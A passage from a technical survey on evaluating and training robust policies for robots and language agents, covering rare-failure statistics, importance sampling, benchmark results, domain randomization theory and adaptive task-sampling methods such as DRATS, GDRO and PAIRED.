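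Intervals based on repeated episodes with one policy also leave out variation between training runs. Training with a different random seed might produce a policy that performs poorly in a different condition, so it is better to train several policies and report how much their results vary. If developers use the measured gaps to choose which environments to train on, they need new test episodes for the next evaluation.

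### Rare failures

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This probability is 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials with no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Ten thousand random trials without a failure put the overall failure rate below about 0.03%. But a condition that makes up 1% of the trials appears only about 100 times, so the failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 3%.

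*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 0.036% of episodes, or about one in 2,800. Random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to find 100 failures. Even with 100 failures, the estimated rate would be accurate only to within about 20% either way.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of trials in each condition, then weights the results by how common each condition is. For the policy that always fails in 1% of cases, a random test of 1,000 episodes includes only about 10 of those cases, while a stratified test could include 500 and show the failure clearly. The margin of error on the average rises from 1.5 points to 1.9, and the evaluator has to know which conditions to separate.

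Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution Q that favors likely failures, then corrects for the difference from the true distribution P:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ_i f(z_i) × P(z_i) / Q(z_i)

Here f(z_i) is 1 if the policy fails on test case z_i and 0 otherwise. If ice makes up 1% of real floors but 50% of test floors, each failure on ice counts as 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every case in which the policy might fail. If some of those cases are extremely unlikely under Q, a single failure in one of them can have a very large weight. Drawing a tenth of the cases from P prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 10.

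In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared how much computation importance sampling and uniform sampling needed for three small language models. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each by varying the names and numbers. A model failed on a version if most of its answers were wrong. To learn the sampling distribution Q, they started from a uniform distribution and shifted it toward the names and numbers in the failed versions over 10 rounds. They included these rounds in the total computation.

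On one template, with 16 answers per version, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many test cases as importance sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With other models and templates, the factor ranged from about 1 to 17. It was about 1 for a template on which the same model failed in 2.6% of versions, because the failures were too spread out for Q to target. Kim and colleagues calculated these factors using the best settings they found, so the factor would probably be smaller on a first attempt.

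*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers. For most prompts, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for failures without estimating how common they are. An algorithm proposes test cases, observes how close the policy comes to failing, and uses the results to propose harder ones. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two methods that learn where to look found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system after random simulation had found none.

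The results of such a search don't give the failure rate in normal use, because the search chose which attempts to make. If it finds 200 failures in 10,000 attempts, the rate in normal use isn't necessarily 2%. If it finds none, the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

A search also has to sample widely before it can concentrate. *ROBOGATE* (2026) compares ways to allocate 20,000 trials of a robot arm. In one, half the trials covered the whole range of conditions and the other half concentrated on the boundary between success and failure. A model fitted to these trials predicted failures slightly better than one fitted to 20,000 uniformly sampled trials, scoring 0.780 instead of 0.754, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

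Evaluators can also prioritize the failures that would do the most harm. Maji (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 824 recorded trials of airline customer-service agents in 70 scenarios, weighting failures such as a wrong payment more heavily than a failed lookup. An algorithm chose each scenario based on the failures already found. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. Its advantage shrank with more trials.

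### Groups that nobody labeled

Dividing the conditions in advance reveals only the failures that someone thought to look for. Kim and colleagues found failures that nobody would have thought to list. In a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a template about sweetened coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from versions in which the water term of the recipe's ratio was 1. In these versions, the model needlessly converted the cup of water into teaspoons.

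Evaluators can find such groups by recording many facts about each episode and fitting a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict failure. The branches with high failure rates are candidate groups. For images or sensor readings, they can look for patterns that the failed episodes share. The truck study used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to summarize the sensor noise in the failures.

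A search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If an evaluator tests 1,000 groups with normal failure rates at the 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to fail unusually often. To avoid reporting these, the evaluator can use half of the data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them. If there are 20 suspicious groups, testing each at the 0.05/20 = 0.25% level keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This standard can miss real problems in small groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported. In a simulator, it may be easiest to run several hundred new episodes in each suspicious group.

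### AgentRobustBench

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested language models that carry out requests by calling software tools. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, for a total of 3,522 altered tasks. They linked each type of alteration to a documented problem, usually a bug report from software for building such agents. The alterations affect four parts of the decision process:

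- Observation (4 types): the user's request contains typos, or Zhou and colleagues have reworded the request or the description of a tool or its parameters.
- Action (6 types): there is an extra tool with the same name as the correct one or a similar function.
- Reward (6 types): similar tools have different stated costs or response times, and their names may mislead. For example, a tool with "Budget" in its name may be the more expensive one.
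- Transition (6 types): the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the model has to try again.

The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls for six of the 21 models. Zhou and colleagues trained the last two themselves.

| Model | Unaltered | All altered | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 27.0 | 38.3 |
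| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 52.9 | 71.0 | 60.5 | 28.5 | 49.8 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| ToolRL-3B (unaltered training) | 63.8 | 40.4 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR-Mixed (half altered) | 65.8 | 46.1 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full (all altered) | 64.3 | 46.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Typos and rewording lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average, while the reward and transition alterations lowered most models' scores far more. Larger models were not reliably more robust. With transition errors, the score of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 dropped by 38 points, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version dropped by 29.

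Scores also vary within groups. Among the transition errors, o4-mini scored 66.8% after a malformed response and 62.3% after a timeout, but 9.5% after an authentication error and 7.0% when the service rejected a call for exceeding its rate limit. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the variation among transition errors as small compared with that among models. Only a correct retry counts as a success. This rule makes sense after a timeout, but asking the user may be better after an error message about invalid or expired credentials.

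Two of the reward types are also questionable because they add a copy of the correct tool with an abbreviated name and count only the copy as correct. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and a model that calls "country_info.capital" gets no credit because the expected answer is "cou_info.cap". On these two types, o4-mini scored 10% to 11%, compared with 55% to 61% on the other four.

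Zhou and colleagues did not train specialists for each alteration, so the drop from the unaltered score is not an optimality gap. Some altered tasks may be harder. Many of the action and reward types apply to only some of the 199 tasks, so part of the drop may also come from a different mix of tasks.

The randomized training shows what a model can gain from practice on altered tasks. ToolRL-3B learned with GRPO from about 4,000 unaltered examples. Zhou and colleagues repeated this training from the same 3-billion-parameter starting model but replaced half or all of the examples with altered ones. They used observation, action and reward alterations but no transition errors.

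Replacing all the examples raised accuracy on altered tasks from 40.4% to 46.3%. Accuracy on unaltered tasks showed no measurable loss, but the margin of error there is 6.5 points, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. Reward accuracy improved most, and action accuracy hardly changed, even though the training included both. Each result comes from a single training run, and the margins of error cover only the choice of test tasks, not variation between runs.

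Accuracy after transition errors rose by 9 points, although the model had never practiced on them. It gave up less often, with failures that had no second tool call falling from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. Training on observation and action alterations alone also raised accuracy on reward alterations from 18.8% to 23.0%. An equally large training set that included reward alterations raised it further, to 30.3%.

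### Consistency on easy questions

The models in AgentRobustBench are small or fairly old, but current frontier models also have weak spots that an average score hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

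Kelly and colleagues compared single-try accuracy with the probability that all 16 tries on a family of questions are correct, with four tries per question. The second measure is stricter. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but four tries chosen at random from those six are all correct only a third of the time.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
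|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right in 92.4% of families because it failed a few questions almost every time and nearly always got the others right. If it had been equally likely to fail on every try, the figure would have been only about 70%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

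Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on all 16 tries by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but only 3 points in vision.

These scores don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in earlier tests. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not answer them repeatedly or try the variants, so there is no human score for consistency. Kelly and colleagues also did not train specialist models, so we can't tell from the results how much of the shortfall comes from using one model for every task.

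The variants also revealed hard cases nobody had labeled in advance. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. To check whether such patterns could be chance, Kelly and colleagues looked at the families that at least three models had failed. On average, the most-failed question received 61% of the failures, versus an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question.

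## How much variation to train on

A wider range of training conditions covers more of what a robot may meet, but it makes learning harder and behavior more cautious. Suppose a robot falls if its speed exceeds the floor's grip, which it can't measure. Its return is its speed if it stays upright and 0 if it falls. If training draws the grip uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1, the speed with the highest average return is 0.9. With a range of 0.7 to 1.3, that speed drops to 0.7.

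On a floor with a grip of 1, the robot trained on the narrow range gets a return of 0.9 and the one trained on the wide range gets 0.7. On a floor with a grip of 0.8, the narrow-range robot falls and gets 0, while the wide-range robot still gets 0.7. If these are the only two kinds of real floor, the narrow range is better on average only when fewer than 22% of floors have the lower grip.

This example assumes perfect training, so the lost speed comes entirely from compromise. A wider range can also increase the training shortfall, because the same number of episodes must cover more conditions. If the ranges for five parameters each double in width, only 1/32 of the episodes, or about 3%, fall inside all five original ranges.

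### A humanoid trained on three ranges

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 meters tall and weighs about 100 kg. The policies had to follow commands to walk at a given speed. The table shows three of the parameters and the root-mean-square error in forward speed:

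| | Narrow | Intermediate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part (× normal) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength (× normal) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Delay before a command takes effect (ms) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 15 |
| Forward-speed error (m/s) | 0.3452 | 0.2013 | 0.2651 |

The error was lowest with the intermediate range, 32% higher with the wide range, and 71% higher with the narrow range. Cha and colleagues attribute the wide range's higher error to conservative behavior, but they don't explain why the narrow range did worst.

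The likely reason is a change of simulator. The policies were trained in the Isaac Gym simulator, and the figure of 0.2013 also appears in their tests in another simulator, MuJoCo. Simulators can calculate contact forces and joint movements differently, so even a robot with normal parameters in MuJoCo may move unlike any robot in the narrow Isaac Gym range. The wider ranges would have prepared the policy better for that difference.

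The choice of range made little difference to sideways walking and turning. All the ranges changed together, so the experiment can't show which parameter needed more variation.

### Three algorithms and five widths

The best width could also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomization and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges. The range for body mass widened from 0.85–1.15 times normal to 0.5–1.8 times normal.

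Hamed and colleagues then tested the policies in 15 environments close to normal and 15 "shifted" ones further away. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none had a consistent advantage. In the environments close to normal, training on the narrowest set of ranges often improved on no randomization, but widening the ranges further could undo some of the gain. The two widest sets included all the shifted environments, but policies trained on them did not consistently beat those trained on narrower sets there. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrowest set did well in the shifted environments even though the set excluded them.

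Part of the explanation may be that the widest set spreads training thinly. Only about 1 in 600 of its episodes has all five parameters within the narrowest ranges. Policies trained on the narrow ranges also had an easier test here than in the humanoid study, because they were trained and tested in the same simulator.

The results probably understate how hard it is to train on wide ranges. Hamed and colleagues report only the best training run for each combination of algorithm and width, so a width at which most runs fail could still look good.

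### Setting the range by hand or by success

Engineers usually choose ranges by hand, starting from measurements and manufacturers' specifications. They train a policy, test it and adjust the ranges. This is slow. Each of Cha and colleagues' policies trained on nearly a billion simulated steps, and testing every combination of three range widths for each of 10 parameters would take 59,049 such runs. Engineers therefore tend to try a few settings and rely on judgment.

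Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges as the policy succeeds. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. It works as follows:

1. Start with a single simulated environment, so that every range has zero width.
2. In some episodes, set one parameter to the edge of its range and draw the others as usual.
3. After enough of these episodes, move that edge outward if the average performance is above an upper threshold, or inward if it is below a lower one.
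4. Keep doing this for every edge while the policy continues to train.

The policy masters easy conditions before it meets harder ones, and a range stops growing when the policy performs too poorly at the edge of that range. The engineer still has to choose the thresholds. Success in simulation doesn't show which conditions occur in reality. For example, a range for gravity could keep growing even though gravity hardly varies on Earth, and a policy that can't infer the current gravity might become needlessly cautious.

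### Fitting the distribution to real data

SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses real trials to correct the training distribution. It trains a policy in simulation, then runs it both on the real robot and in simulators with different parameters. It shifts the distribution toward parameters that reproduce the real movements, limiting the size of each shift, then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

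The drawback of such methods is that they need repeated trials on hardware, some of which may be unsafe. Offline domain randomization avoids this by using a fixed set of recordings. In *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyze a version that fits a normal distribution p over the simulator's parameters ξ. Each recording i consists of a state s_i, an action a_i and the next state s'_i. The method chooses the mean and spread of p to maximize

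Σ_i log [ E over ξ ~ p of P_ξ(s'_i | s_i, a_i) ]

where P_ξ is the probability of the transition in a simulator with parameters ξ. Parameters that make the recorded transitions likely therefore get more weight. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from p.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this estimate is consistent: as the number of recordings grows, the mean of p converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, then, the method stops randomizing altogether. The proof assumes that

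- the real system matches one of the possible simulators;
- the parameters lie within known bounds, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with them;
- every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution;
- only the true parameters, with zero spread, reproduce the real transition probabilities everywhere.

Chen and colleagues argue that if some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators, the policy with the best average performance loses at most MC in any one of them. The factor M appears because uniform randomization gives the real system a probability of only 1/M. If the real system has probability α instead, the limit is C/α. A fitted distribution that gives the real system a probability of at least one half therefore lowers the limit to 2C, however many simulators there are.

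With enough recordings, fitting therefore improves the bounds on the gap by a factor of M:

| Family of simulators | Uniform randomization | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| M simulators, each pair clearly different somewhere | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| M simulators, some perhaps nearly identical | √(M³ H log(MH)) | √(M H log(MH)) |

H is again the number of steps in an episode, and the table omits factors that don't depend on M or H. The table's entries are upper limits, so the actual gap need not shrink by a factor of M. The consistency theorem also doesn't give the number of recordings that is enough for a particular robot.

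### How much data each method needs

If the estimate eventually becomes exact, an engineer could skip randomization and train on the estimate alone. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, examine when this works for linear systems with quadratic costs. They compare three methods, all of which first estimate the system's parameters from N experiments:

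- Certainty equivalence designs the best controller for the estimate, as if it were exact.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a confidence region around the estimate, with every point in the region equally likely.
- Robust control minimizes the largest optimality gap over the same region. This is minimax regret rather than the more usual worst-case objective.

One of their examples shows how certainty equivalence can fail. The system is x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t plus noise, and the objective penalizes large commands u. The true value of a is 1.05, but the estimate is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate is u = −0.0424x, which multiplies x by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 at each step of the true system. x therefore grows without limit, although the estimate was only 4% too low.

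Robust control avoids this controller if the confidence region includes the true value. Domain randomization also avoids it if the region extends past 1.0424, because the controller fails to stabilize systems past that value, which makes its average cost infinite. Averaging gives less protection for a walking robot, because a fall reduces the return by only a finite amount.

Fujinami and colleagues derive these bounds, omitting constants and the data requirements that all three methods share:

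| Method | Excess cost with plenty of data | Experiments that are enough for the bound to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(G) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(G) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d ‖G‖ / N | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

The matrix G combines how much harm parameter errors do with how imprecisely one experiment measures the parameters. Its trace, tr(G), adds up the contributions of all d parameters, while d‖G‖ counts every parameter as if it were the worst. If three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1, the excess cost is 12/N for certainty equivalence and domain randomization, and 30/N for robust control.

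All three bounds halve when the amount of data doubles, and no method can improve on tr(G)/N by more than a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is less efficient with plenty of data, but they haven't proved it.

In the last column, ‖P‖ is larger for systems that are harder to control, and ‖B‖ measures how strongly the commands act. r describes how large a region of uncertainty can be before a controller designed for one system in it fails to stabilize another. In many systems, r is large enough that robust control needs far less data than certainty equivalence.

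The bound for domain randomization requires more data than the one for certainty equivalence. But in 500 simulated repetitions with a three-dimensional system, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the rate of certainty equivalence. It also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. The data requirements in the table are sufficient but not necessary, so the one for domain randomization is probably higher than it needs to be.

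The analysis also implies that the width of the training distribution should be proportional to that of the confidence region. Randomization adds a term to the bound proportional to the distribution's variance, so doubling the width quadruples that term. The width of the confidence region is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. If the training distribution narrows at the same rate, the extra term falls as 1/N, as fast as the loss from errors in the estimate itself.

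### When the fitted distribution is wrong

A fitted distribution can be too narrow and centered on the wrong values, which leaves the policy almost as exposed as certainty equivalence does. To prevent this, Fickinger and colleagues add a bonus for spread to DROPO, an existing method of offline domain randomization. They tested it on a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the largest about 167 kg. With 20 recorded trajectories, the bonus reduced the combined error in the masses from 6.19 kg to 1.44 kg. With 40, it reduced the error from 3.35 kg to 2.28 kg. The error with the bonus was larger with 40 trajectories than with 20, so chance probably affected the size of these gains. The test did not measure how well policies trained on these estimates performed.

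More data won't correct the distribution if the recordings lack the necessary information. For example, recordings of a robot that never carries a load can't be used to learn how its motors behave under one. Without assuming that the data identify the true parameters, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, some of which may be far from the truth.

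Recordings can also be accurate but unrepresentative. The consistency theorem assumes one true set of parameters, which is reasonable for the mass of a robot's leg but not for the friction of every floor it will walk on. Data from a dry laboratory could narrow the friction range so much that the robot falls on wet floors. Engineers can safely narrow the ranges of quantities that stay the same, but they need to keep enough variation in those that will change during use, or rely on a policy that adapts after deployment.

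The most serious error is a family of simulators that doesn't include the real system. For this case, Fickinger and colleagues' proof gives

gap on the real system ≤ gap in the fitted simulation + 2H²Δ

where Δ, between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state. If no simulator in the family is accurate, Δ may stay large however much data there is. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no gap can exceed H, and the bound is informative only if Δ is below 1/(2H). For episodes of 1,000 steps, that is 0.0005.

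Cha and colleagues tested humanoid policies on differences that their simulator's parameters could not represent. They compared ordinary randomization over the intermediate range with a method that adds disturbances to the joint torques. In half of the simulated robots, a neural network calculates these disturbances from the robot's state, using random weights that change every episode. The disturbances can imitate effects such as springiness in the joints without a separate parameter for each effect.

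The choice of what to vary in training can matter more than how widely to vary it. On soft, rough simulated ground and with altered feet, the policies from all three runs of ordinary randomization fell within 6 seconds, while the policies trained with random torques walked for the full 60 seconds. On the real robot, with heavier feet, extra batteries and a gym mat underfoot, all the ordinary policies fell again and all the random-torque policies succeeded. The added robustness did not make the robot worse at following speed commands under normal simulated conditions, where its forward-speed error was 0.1337 m/s, compared with 0.2013 m/s for ordinary randomization.

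### Variation for language agents

Developers of language agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) often can't describe future uses as a range of parameters. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined which training environments best preserve an agent's performance in other domains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four environments at a time and tested it on the other three, running each experiment three times. In preliminary tests, success rose in the training environment while it fell elsewhere.

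| Training environment | Task | Information in each state | Planning complexity | Performance in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target on a grid | 3,114 | 44.0 | High |
| SciWorld | Do experiments in a simulated laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | High |
| WebShop | Find a product in an online shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | Medium |
| ALFWorld | Do household tasks | 1,572 | 42.0 | Low |

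Planning complexity depends on how often an existing policy reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. Training on environments with more information to process and harder planning was associated with better performance in other environments. Realism and similarity to the test environment mattered less. For example, training on the Sokoban puzzle led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's tasks are much more like SciWorld's.

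Four environments are too few to establish a general pattern, so Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of information directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant content to the agent's observations during training, which consistently improved performance in other domains. This result is better evidence than the comparison of environments because the task stayed the same.

Like random textures in a video game, irrelevant text doesn't change which action is best, so adding it creates no cost of compromise.

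Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in new domains, even when this did not improve results in the training environment. Preliminary training on example solutions protected performance during later reinforcement learning in the domains that the examples covered, but performance dropped significantly in domains that they left out.

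## Training more on the conditions where the policy does badly

Once engineers have chosen which conditions to train on, they still have to divide the training time among them. Equal shares can waste effort on conditions that the policy has already mastered. Many methods instead adjust the shares during training, in a loop of four steps:

1. Score each condition by how badly the policy does there.
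2. Draw the high-scoring conditions more often, or give them more weight in each update.
3. Train the policy for a while.
4. Score the conditions again.

Engineers rarely know the best achievable return, so they usually can't score conditions by the optimality gap, which would be the natural choice. The methods differ mainly in which score they use instead.

### Sampling tasks by their return gap

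Corrado and colleagues apply the loop to a fixed list of k tasks. Their method, Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling (DRATS), gives each task i a reference return R_i that the policy should reach. If J_i is the policy's current return, the return gap is

g_i = max(R_i − J_i, 0)

DRATS tries to make the largest gap as small as possible. If each reference is the best achievable return, this is minimax regret.

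The largest gap is also the highest average gap that any choice of sampling probabilities q can produce, because the average peaks when q always picks the worst task. But always training on the worst task works badly. The worst task can change from one update to the next, progress on it may not help the others, and the algorithm can't estimate the gap in a task that it never samples. DRATS therefore chooses q to maximize the average gap minus a penalty for departing from equal sampling:

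Σ_i q_i g_i − (1/η) Σ_i q_i log(k q_i)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal sampling, which is zero when all tasks are equally likely. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one task to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to q_i equals the same constant C for every task:

g_i − (1/η)(log(k q_i) + 1) = C

Solving for q_i, and choosing C so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

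q_i = exp(η g_i) / Σ_j exp(η g_j)

Suppose three tasks have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their shares depend on η:

| η | Task A (gap 0.1) | Task B (gap 0.1) | Task C (gap 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |

If training then reduces the gap in task C to 0.3, its share at η = 3 falls from 80% to 48%.

In practice, DRATS rescales the gaps to between 0 and 1, moves only part of the way to the new shares at each update, and keeps every task above a minimum share. In the larger experiments, this minimum was a quarter of an equal share.

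Corrado and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, every task's average gap over those rounds is at most ε above the smallest achievable worst gap. The number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε². The proof assumes that, whatever tasks the learning algorithm receives, it does almost as well over the whole run as the best fixed policy. Simple gradient methods guarantee this for convex problems, but training a neural network is not convex. The bound also applies only to the average over all the policies that training produces, so the final policy could still be poor.

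### Results on robots and robot arms

In the experiment with six simulated robots, DRATS was the only rule with which the policy learned to control both the Ant and the Humanoid.

Corrado and colleagues then tested DRATS on MT10 and MT50, sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. DRATS had the highest average return on both, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks. Early in training on MT10, it shifted practice toward pushing an object, picking and placing one, and inserting the peg. After 6 million steps, its returns on these tasks were already higher than those equal sampling reached at the end of training.

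One alternative rule trained more on tasks whose returns were changing fastest, and another on tasks whose returns the critic predicted worst. On MT50, neither did better than equal sampling, because both tended to select the easier tasks. Progress can be a poor guide to which tasks need more training. For example, the Humanoid's return rises so slowly at first that a rule based on progress gives it less training, even though the policy is still far from controlling it.

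A third competing method, adapted from SMT (2024), trained mostly on the few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns. When a task's return passed a threshold, the method abruptly moved most of that task's training to other tasks. The policy then forgot the task and had to learn it again, so returns on several hard tasks repeatedly rose and collapsed.

This result may not apply to the original SMT, which reuses old experience and periodically resets the network. Corrado and colleagues trained with PPO, which discards old experience, and left out the resets.

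The tests with four small mazes also measured how closely the estimated gradient matched the true one. Reaching the same modest accuracy in every maze took data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4, from the easiest maze to the hardest.

Giving the harder mazes more weight doesn't supply that data, and it was less efficient than treating the mazes equally. It slowed learning in the easy mazes, where the shared network could have learned skills for the hardest one. Concentrating on the hardest maze from the start was slow for the same reason. DRATS was faster because it favored the hardest maze while still training on the others. Corrado and colleagues compared sampling and weighting only in these mazes, so the difference could be smaller elsewhere.

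### Two group-robust methods for language models

Group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) means training for the worst group instead of the average. Training sets for language models contain thousands of prompts, too many to score each one reliably. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore sort about 14,000 mathematics problems into 10 groups by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves.

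Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, tracks the average training loss in each group and multiplies the advantages of that group's problems by a weight that grows exponentially with the loss. It does not change how problems are sampled.

A larger weight can't help with a problem on which every attempt fails, because all the advantages there are zero.

Prompt-GDRO doesn't put most weight on the hardest group. Early in training, it gave more weight to problems that were easier than average. Later, it gave the most weight to groups where the model solved 60% to 90% of problems at least once in eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model solves these problems on about 11% to 25% of single attempts. One likely reason is that the training loss is a poor measure of failure, because GRPO's advantages average zero for each prompt however often the model answers correctly.

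The second method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the weights fixed and varies the number of attempts per problem, with the average held at four. Extra attempts reduce the noise in a gradient estimate. Panaganti and colleagues show that total noise is lowest when the number of attempts per problem in group b is proportional to √v_b, where v_b is the variance from a single attempt in that group.

For example, suppose two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9. The best allocation is two attempts per problem in the first group and six in the second. Dividing each group's variance by its number of attempts gives an average of 1.0, compared with 1.25 if both groups get four attempts. Rollout-GDRO isn't given the variances, so it learns from the observed losses which numbers of attempts work best in each group. It keeps the average at four with a penalty on each attempt that rises when the model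 uses too many.

Panaganti and colleagues tested the two methods separately on three sizes of Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 9% to 13%. All three methods used the same number of attempts on average, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. But each result comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so chance may have affected the differences.

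These averages also don't show whether the hardest problems benefited. On AIME, the competition problems with the lowest scores, average accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points. A smaller experiment on another set of mathematics problems measured this more directly. Prompt-GDRO raised single-attempt accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

### Building new conditions with PAIRED

There are too many possible mazes to list, so in unsupervised environment design, engineers specify only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and an algorithm called the teacher chooses the details. Researchers call each resulting condition a level, as in a video game, and they call the policy being trained the student.

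Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced this framework and a method called PAIRED. It trains the teacher, the student and a second policy, the antagonist, together:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the student's gap as the antagonist's highest return minus the student's average return.
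4. Updates reward the teacher and the antagonist for a larger gap, and the student for a smaller one.

A teacher rewarded for the student's failures can wall off the maze's goal. PAIRED removes this incentive by rewarding the teacher for how much better a second agent, the antagonist, does than the student. If the goal is walled off, both agents fail and the gap is zero. As the student masters simple mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones to produce a gap. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, students trained this way could solve difficult new mazes that students trained on random mazes or with a worst-case teacher could not.

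The method is theoretically justified if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the teacher nor the student can improve its result by changing only its own behavior. The teacher then builds the levels where the student falls furthest short of the optimal policy, and the student minimizes this largest gap.

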